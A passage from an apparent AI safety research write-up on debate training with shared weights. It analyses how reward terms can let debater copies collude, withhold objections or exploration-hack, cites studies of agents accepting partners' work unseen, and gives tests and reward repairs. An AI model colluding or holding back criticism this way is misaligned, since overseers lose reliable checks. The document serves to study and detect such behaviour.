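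Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the learning rate they used for their single-player baseline, to keep two-player training stable. This is consistent with rotation causing the instability but doesn't confirm it, since they don't say what the cause was and saw no clear cycles at the lower rate. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a gradient correction that counteracts the rotation and allows higher learning rates, but it requires some extra computation per step. They tested it only in basic experiments with small networks, and a developer would have to adapt it for shared weights.

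### A separate baseline for each role

Most training methods subtract a baseline from the raw reward, usually an average reward, so that the model learns from doing better or worse than expected. When one network plays both roles, it matters whether that average covers both roles together or each one separately. Near the honest equilibrium of the checking game, Alice earns about 0.9 and Bob about 0.1, so the average over both roles is 0.5. Against that baseline, every sound answer looks 0.4 better than expected and every response Bob makes to one looks 0.4 worse. Training would reinforce almost anything Alice writes and discourage almost anything Bob writes. These errors average out over many samples, but they add a lot of noise to each update. With separate baselines of 0.9 and 0.1, a sound answer scores zero and a flawed answer that Bob catches scores −0.7.

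In their attacker–defender game, Liu and colleagues subtract each role's average reward and divide by that role's standard deviation. They call this step critical for letting one model learn from opposite reward signals. Dividing by a standard deviation only rescales a player's reward, so it doesn't create new opportunities for collusion. But when the players share weights, it can change where training ends up. In the network with a single adjustable number, giving Alice's reward twice the weight of Bob's makes the share of flawed answers settle at 13.3% instead of 100%.

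The clearest evidence for separate baselines comes from *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a single network to play both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. Each player's turns received that player's final reward minus a baseline, the running average reward for that game and role. Without this baseline, the model's reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests dropped from 44% to 40%. With the baseline, its responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40% to 47%. The paper gives two different times for the collapse in reasoning, within 100 training steps in one place and after 200 in another.

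The comparison was with no baseline, which in these games is equivalent to subtracting a single average over both roles, because the two players' rewards always add to zero and so their combined average is zero. The improvement must therefore come from treating the roles (or the games) separately.

The loss of reasoning in *SPIRAL* wasn't collusion, because neither side can raise the total reward in a zero-sum game. But if the same thing happened in a debate, the judge would hear few good objections from either side, much as if the debaters had agreed to hold back. Win rates wouldn't reveal the problem, since a network that gets worse in both roles may still win about as often in each role when it plays itself.

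### Do copies collude more easily?

Two copies of a model have roughly equal ability, so neither wins simply by being stronger. But they tend to share blind spots, so if Alice overlooks a flaw in her own answer, Bob may not be able to see it either. That would make the debate less useful even without collusion.

Copies may also find it easier to coordinate. Each can predict what the other will do, and a model might reason that its copy, facing the same choice from the other side, will decide the same way. In the toy game, a debater who reasons like this compares only two outcomes, both objecting and both staying silent. Either outcome gives it 0.5, so it gains nothing from silence. With a penalty on double objections, debaters who choose independently keep objecting until the penalty reaches 0.3, but debaters who expect to choose alike prefer silence at any penalty above zero. A penalty on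 whoever draws an objection has the same effect, even though it is separable.

Training that gives each role its own reward discourages this reasoning. Because a language model samples its words, the copies sometimes act differently. When only one debater objects, it gets a higher reward if there is a penalty for being objected to, or if the penalty for both debaters objecting is small enough. But if the model already reasons this way before debate training, training may remove the habit only in the kinds of debate it covers.

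### Opposed goals and different beliefs

Identical beliefs remove one route to collusion. Two players can have exactly opposed goals and still both like the same plan if they disagree about how it will turn out, just as two people can both be glad to make a bet. Let r_A(a, b) be the share of votes that Alice expects to get, and r_B(a, b) the share that Bob expects her to get. The rewards they expect add up to

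1 + r_A(a, b) − r_B(a, b).

If the players have the same beliefs, this is 1. If they don't, the difference can have an interaction part, so a game that is constant-sum in reality may not be constant-sum in the players' expectations.

In the earlier debate over two pieces of code that both have vulnerabilities, suppose each debater believes its own choice is easier to read and expects to win 60% of debates about readability. Both would then rather argue about readability than have both flaws exposed, which would give each a 50% chance of winning. A deal to stay silent about the flaws would still fail in a single debate, because either debater could expect to win 80% of the time by exposing the other's flaw while its own stayed hidden. But debaters who plan across many debates might keep the deal for fear of retaliation. If each expected to win more than 80% of debates about readability, both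 would stay silent even in a single debate.

Because the actual rewards still add to 1, at least one debater is wrong. Regret depends on actual rewards, so low regret rules out this kind of silence whatever the debaters believe. Differences in belief matter most in situations that training hasn't covered.

Copies with the same information should make the same predictions, which makes such disagreements less likely. But they won't always have the same information. For example, Alice may make a guess in her hidden reasoning, which Bob never sees. She still has some protection, because if Bob readily accepts a plan, she can take this as a sign that he expects to win and should become less confident of winning herself.

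### Learned goals can differ from the reward

A constant-sum reward also doesn't guarantee that the debaters learn constant-sum goals. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, and a model may have earned it by pursuing a goal that usually coincided with winning. Suppose the network has learned to get the judge to accept its answer when it plays Alice, and to get the judge to repeat its criticism when it plays Bob. In most training debates, only one of these happens. But if Bob raises a harmless fault, the judge may repeat it and still accept the answer. Both debaters then achieve their goals, even if the answer has a serious flaw that Bob never mentioned.

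If such debates were common in training, Bob would lose them and learn to do something else. The danger is in debates unlike those the network trained on, because low regret during training is weak evidence about what the debaters will do in them.

Sharing weights could make collusion less likely or more likely. A shared network may learn one idea of winning and apply it to both roles, such as getting the judge to name its own side. The debaters then remain opposed even if this idea doesn't quite match the reward. The network could also learn a goal that doesn't refer to either side, such as ending the debate quickly, and both copies would then pursue the same goal. A constant-sum reward doesn't directly encourage such a goal, but it wouldn't remove it as long as pursuing it made neither role lose verdicts.

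No debate experiment seems to have tested directly whether copies of a model coordinate. In Liu and colleagues' attacker–defender game, the attacker still competed when it shared a network with the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, but when attacker and defender shared a network and trained together, no tactic made up more than 30%. The defender also became more robust to attacks from outside the game, so the two roles had not simply settled into undemanding play.

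The closest test in debate extends the experiment in which Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers. With a weakened judge, they also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict, which meant defending Alice whenever she was wrong. At first, Bob often missed obvious errors or conceded to clearly flawed mathematics. After training with opposed rewards, Alice's peak accuracy again roughly matched its level in debates without the misleading prompts. However, Bob still invented errors, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable than with the normal prompts. Opposed rewards can evidently break up prompted cooperation. But Kenton and colleagues consider prompted misalignment a relatively mild test, and coordination learned in training could be harder to remove.

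## Checking a trained pair and repairing the reward

Developers can test a trained pair for learned coordination using the reward logs and saved checkpoints from its training run, plus some extra training. The tests below are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

### Logging the sum of the rewards

For every training debate, the developer should log the sum of the two rewards and record the verdict's contribution and each added term separately. The verdict should contribute exactly 1 to the sum. If it doesn't, some rule is changing one debater's share without adjusting the other's.

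If the sum of the debaters' rewards, including penalties and bonuses, stays constant, they cannot gain by coordinating. If it rises during training, they are incurring fewer penalties or collecting more bonuses, which may or may not be harmful. In the objection game with a penalty of 0.4 on both debaters when both object, the rewards total 0.55 on average if the debaters choose independently at equilibrium, and 1 if they take turns. But if the penalty falls on whoever objects, the sum also climbs to 1, because silence is then best for each debater individually. The logged sum looks much the same in both cases, and it could also rise because the debaters have learned to write more concisely.

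### Swapping partners

The re-pairing test can separate coordination from these other causes. The developer saves a set of checkpoints and has Alice from each one debate Bob from every other. If the two share a network, the developer loads one checkpoint for Alice's turns and another for Bob's. Subtracting the new pairs' average joint reward from the original pairs' average gives an estimate of the correlation gain, which limits how far the debaters' marginals can be from an equilibrium. The verdict contributes 1 to every pair's joint reward, so any difference between the averages comes from the terms added to the verdict. Comparing the averages for each of these terms shows which is responsible.

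Suppose the debaters take turns objecting under the joint charge of 0.4. Each original pair earns 1 in total. After re-pairing, both debaters object in a quarter of debates, which lowers the average total to 0.8, so the correlation gain is 0.2. The test can miss this pattern if the developer saves a checkpoint every hundred rounds, because those rounds are all even-numbered and the same debater objects in each of them. Saving at random intervals avoids this.

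Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version of this test that swaps partners between training runs differing only in their random seed. In laser tag on a small map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 points in total, but pairs from different runs scored only 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the hardest map the loss was 72%. In two games that seemed to need no coordination, the losses were 0.3% and 2%.

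Swapping between runs can catch conventions that swapping checkpoints within a single run would miss. Suppose under the same joint charge, Alice always objects and Bob never does in half of the runs, and the roles are reversed in the other half. Within a single run, every pair earns 1 and the test detects no problem. When agents are swapped between runs, a quarter of the new pairs both object, and the average drops to 0.8. But if every run settles on the same convention, such as mutual silence under a large bonus for unchallenged answers, neither version of the test will detect it.

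The runs probably don't need to use different code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) trained 176 policies in 22 implementations of algorithms for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. The policies did as well with partners from other implementations as with partners from other seeds of the same implementation. The paper also warns that when there are few seeds, a few unusual ones can distort the average, since each seed takes part in many pairings. The games were cooperative, so the result may not carry over to debate.

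A drop in reward after re-pairing doesn't prove collusion. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that agents trained together with a standard method did much worse with new partners on collaborative tasks, where they had nobody to deceive. Debaters may also have simply grown used to each other's style. The developer should therefore also compare the judge's accuracy with the original and re-paired debaters on questions with known answers. If the original pairs earn more and the judge is less accurate when they debate, their play fits the definition of collusion.

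Swapping partners can also show whether a bad habit belongs to one agent or to the pair. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studies two AI agents that review each other's work over ten episodes. An agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log, but the log exceeds the message limit. Both agents earn a shared reward whenever a verdict matches the truth. Because the work is right about 87% of the time, agents who follow the rule are repeatedly marked wrong, and they start to accept work unseen. The original model did so in 72.5% of its reviews. The researchers then trained a copy to follow the rule and paired it with the original. The trained copy accepted unseen work in 8.5% of its reviews, while its untrained partner still did so in 69.0%.

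Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept each other's work without looking at it. Under the definition used here, this is closer to a case of the reward favouring the wrong strategy, because an agent without the log does better by accepting whatever verdict its partner gives. The untrained agent's behaviour hardly depended on its partner, so we expect re-pairing to show little correlation gain.

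### Cross-play between neighbouring checkpoints

The nearest published measurement for debate comes from Kenton and colleagues. In a run with a 100-word limit for Bob, they matched each debater against opponents from the same point in training, 5% earlier and 5% later. Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently.

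They ran this comparison because a stable win rate in ordinary training can mean that both debaters have stopped learning, that both are improving equally fast, or that they are colluding. In the objection game, for example, each debater averages half the votes whether both always object, both stay silent or they take turns objecting.

We can't calculate the correlation gain from their results, because they recorded only Alice's win rate, and her share of the votes and Bob's add to 1 for any pair. To measure the gain, a developer would also have to record the word-limit and format penalties. The checkpoints should also be further apart, since neighbouring checkpoints may share any habit that changes slowly.

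The same table of results gives a lower bound on regret. For Alice, the bound is the highest average reward that any of her checkpoints earns against all of Bob's, minus the average reward of the original pairs. If the debaters take turns objecting under a joint charge of 0.28, for example, the bound is 0.01, which is her exact regret. In general, regret may be higher than the bound, because the best strategy may not be among the checkpoints.

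### Training a fresh critic

A developer can look for better strategies outside the saved checkpoints by freezing Alice and training a new Bob against her. If the new Bob earns more than the old one did, the old one wasn't playing his best reply to Alice. Lanctot and colleagues use a measure called NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply. A program can calculate NashConv exactly for a small poker game. In debate, the new Bob's gain over the old one is only a lower bound on Bob's part of the sum. Training a new Alice against a frozen Bob gives a lower bound on her part.

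The new critic is worth training twice, once on the full reward and once on the verdict alone. In the checking game with a charge of 0.15 per check, Alice gives flawed answers 20% of the time at equilibrium and Bob checks one answer in 15. On the full reward, a new Bob who always checks earns 0.09, the same as the old one, so this comparison reveals no problem. On the verdict alone, the new Bob earns 0.24 and the old one earns 0.10. This pattern suggests that the charge is suppressing criticism. If the new Bob also earns more on the full reward, the old one either hadn't learned to play well or was holding back.

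If the new critic wins more often, it may be fooling the judge. Without a word limit, for instance, it might win by padding its critiques. On questions with known answers, the developer can check whether the extra wins come from debates in which Alice was wrong.

If the critic gains nothing, the result is also hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob could learn to recognise wrong answers but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. A developer could therefore train the critic to classify Alice's answers as a control. The new critic should start from a model that hasn't been through debate training, since it might otherwise inherit the old Bob's tendency not to object.

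### Planting known flaws

A planted-flaw test measures how often the existing Bob misses flaws. The developer inserts known flaws into sound answers and counts how many Bob raises. If the developer plants 300 flaws and Bob raises all of them, the developer can be about 95% confident that Bob misses fewer than 1% of flaws of that kind.

A low count doesn't show collusion by itself. In the original checking game, minimax play allows Bob to check as few as one answer in 15. At that rate he would miss about 93% of planted flaws without any deal between the debaters. He may also be unable to find them. To test this, the developer can ask the same model outside the debate whether each answer contains an error. If it finds 90% of the flaws when asked directly and Bob raises only 30% in debate, he is leaving out flaws he could find. Planting the same errors in another model's answers would show whether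 he raises fewer of them when the answers are Alice's.

Planted flaws should also resemble natural ones. When Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers, she at first made unexplained leaps in her reasoning and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. A Bob who catches errors like these may still miss subtle ones. On tasks with known answers, the developer can count natural errors instead of planting flaws. Luo and colleagues did this in their review experiment, where reviews that accepted incorrect work fell from 9.8% of all verdicts to 4.0% after training.

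### Strategies that nobody tries

These tests can all miss a strategy that the debaters never use and a new critic never finds. Buhl and colleagues discuss a deliberate version, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might leave out good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about.

A constant sum doesn't prevent this, because training can reinforce only what the debaters do. If Bob would raise a particular objection once in a million debates, he has less than a 10% chance of raising it in 100,000 debates, and until he raises it, the reward for it cannot change his behaviour.

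Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main reason training might settle somewhere other than the equilibrium they want, though they describe this as mostly a hunch. Their safety case therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models aren't forgoing large rewards. The fresh-critic test could provide some of this evidence. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much when Bob trains further against her, she probably wasn't holding back.

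Another method is to draw many responses from a trusted model and see how much better the best one does. With 64 critiques of an answer, a developer has a 47% chance of seeing an objection that the model makes 1% of the time, but only a 0.006% chance of seeing one that it makes once in a million. The judge should also score the best critique again, because its first score may have been high by chance. Buhl and colleagues suggest other methods, such as looking for signs of unexplored strategies inside the network. They say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap.

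UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also published the sketch as an online post. One of its authors argued in the comments that exploration guarantees would address collusion. A debater who deliberately stays silent about a flaw gives up reward, so evidence that debaters have no large gains left to make is some evidence against collusion.

Another commenter objected that this pushes much of the problem into finding the guarantees. An AI might know a password that the judge could verify but that no search would find by chance. A method that handled such cases would have to draw out anything the AI knows, which the commenter thought might be about as hard as aligning it. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so a developer wouldn't know when the debaters had explored enough.

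The objection seems right about guarantees that cover every possible secret. It weakens evidence about ordinary flaws less, because a critic with different training might well find them. It is unclear how different that critic needs to be. UK AISI's list of research problems, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, includes the question of what kind of independence between models such protocols need. It also warns that AIs may coordinate in ways people don't expect.

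### Training on the difference between the rewards

If swapping partners reveals a correlation gain, the developer can restore the constant sum by training each debater on its own full reward minus its opponent's. If A is Alice's full reward and B is Bob's, Alice trains on A − B and Bob on B − A. These two rewards add to zero in every debate, so the debaters can no longer gain by coordinating.

Any penalty that falls equally on both debaters cancels. In the objection game with a joint penalty, a lone objector now gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the other debater gets −0.6. If both object or both stay silent, each gets 0. Objecting is therefore better by 0.6 whatever the other debater does and however large the penalty is. The per-word penalty in that game also cancels, because both debaters write the same number of words in every outcome.

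A charge on only one debater doesn't cancel. In the checking game where Bob pays 0.15 for each check, Alice's new reward is:

| | Bob checks | Bob passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Flawed answer | −0.45 | 0.9 |

If Alice gives flawed answers in a share f of debates, Bob is indifferent between checking and passing when

0.95 − 1.4f = 0.8 + 0.1f,

which gives f = 10%. This is half the original 20%, because the verdict now counts double. Catching a flaw gains Bob 1.5 instead of 0.75, while a check still costs him 0.15. Halving the charge would have worked equally well.

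More generally, let r be Alice's share of the votes, and let s_A and s_B be the terms added to each debater's reward. Then

A − B = 2[r + (s_A − s_B)/2] − 1.

Apart from the change of scale, each debater keeps half of its own penalties and receives a credit for half of its opponent's. The same kind of credit can restore the constant sum under a KL penalty, and in both cases it rewards each debater for provoking the other's penalties. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per 100 words, and Alice can add 50 words of confusing detail that Bob needs 300 extra words to answer. Her penalty grows by 0.05 and his by 0.3, so her training reward rises by 0.25. Since the verdict counts double, she would give up as much as 12.5 percentage points of the judge's votes to add the confusing detail.

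Large format penalties give a debater a stronger incentive to confuse its opponent into breaking the format, for example when doing so drops the opponent's reward to −1. The developer can leave format penalties out of the subtraction, as long as format failures are rare enough to provide little opportunity for collusion.

Taking the difference also cancels useful shared bonuses, such as one that both debaters receive when the judge reaches the correct verdict. It does not correct for a judge who rewards flawed answers, because it gives the verdict more weight.

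### Other ways to repair the reward

Hard word limits avoid the problem if objections fit within them, because debaters who comply pay nothing.

If a developer keeps a penalty, a smaller coefficient usually helps. In the objection game with a joint charge d, each debater's regret from taking turns is 0.15 − 0.5d. If training brings average regret down to ε, it rules out permanent turn-taking only when

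d < 0.3 − 2ε.

When ε is 0.02, the penalty must be below 0.26, but a smaller penalty may no longer do what the developer added it for.

A developer who needs a reward term only early in training can fade it out. If the term changes a debater's reward by at most w, measuring regret without the term raises that debater's regret by at most w times the share of training in which it applied. For example, if a penalty of 0.15 on Bob's checks applies for the first fifth of training, it adds at most 0.03 to his regret. If each debater's average regret is otherwise 0.01, at most 0.05/0.7, or about 7.1%, of Alice's answers over the whole run can be flawed. With the penalty in place throughout, the limit was 22.9%.

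Fading a term doesn't necessarily undo the habits it created. If Bob has almost stopped objecting by the time the penalty disappears, he may object too rarely to learn that objecting now raises his reward. The developer should fade the term before Bob reaches that point and run the fresh-critic test afterwards. Some terms need to stay, such as a length penalty when the judge still favours long arguments.

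Separate weights stop the roles from interfering with each other but leave the rewards as they were, so any gain from coordinating remains. The agents that Lanctot and colleagues tested had separate networks and still lost up to 72% of their reward with new partners.

If Alice and Bob share a network, a developer who retrains Bob to criticise should keep training Alice too, because training only one role can weaken the other. When Luo and colleagues trained their agents on reviewing alone, the agents' success on their own tasks fell from 85.8% to 80.8%. When the training also rewarded correct work, success was 86.7%.

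Training against a wider range of opponents makes agents depend less on one partner. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against mixtures of policies from several skill levels, which cut the share of reward lost with new partners from 72% to 15% on the hardest laser-tag map. These agents scored slightly less with their own partners than ordinarily trained agents did, but almost three times as much with new partners. In debate, a developer could train each debater against opponents from randomly chosen earlier checkpoints, so that the debaters' moves are less linked by the training round.

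The developer can also plant flaws during training. With a charge of 0.15, Bob has a reason to check only if more than 20% of the answers he sees are flawed. If the developer plants flaws in a tenth of Bob's debates and Bob can't tell which, the flawed share of Alice's own answers falls to 11.1% at equilibrium. If the developer plants them in slightly more than a fifth, Bob does best to check every answer, so Alice has no reason to give flawed ones.

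A penalty for accepting bad work is harder to set. Luo and colleagues analyse adding one to a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If the partner's work is right 87% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about 11 before rejecting unseen work becomes the better choice, and this threshold grows without limit as the partner improves. They instead penalized any acceptance without the complete log, whether or not the work was correct, so the best choice no longer depended on the partner's accuracy. Both agents accepted unseen work in 65.0% of episodes before this training and in 1.0% afterwards.

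### Choosing a repair

The test results can help a developer decide what to try first:

| Test result | Likely problem | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs earn more than new pairs, and the judge is less accurate | An added term rewards coordination | Train on the difference, or reduce the term |
| New critic gains on the verdict alone but not on the full reward | Criticising costs too much | Reduce the charge, or use a hard limit |
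| New critic gains on the full reward by exposing real flaws | The old critic has high regret or is holding back | Train longer against varied opponents, and try separate weights if the roles interfere |
| New critic also wins against correct answers | The judge is easy to fool | Tighten the word limit, add a rebuttal or improve the judge |
| Bob misses planted flaws that he finds when asked directly | He has too little reason to check, or is holding back | Plant flaws during training |
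| No test finds a problem | Possibly none, but some strategies may be unexplored | Repeat the tests with a critic from a different model |
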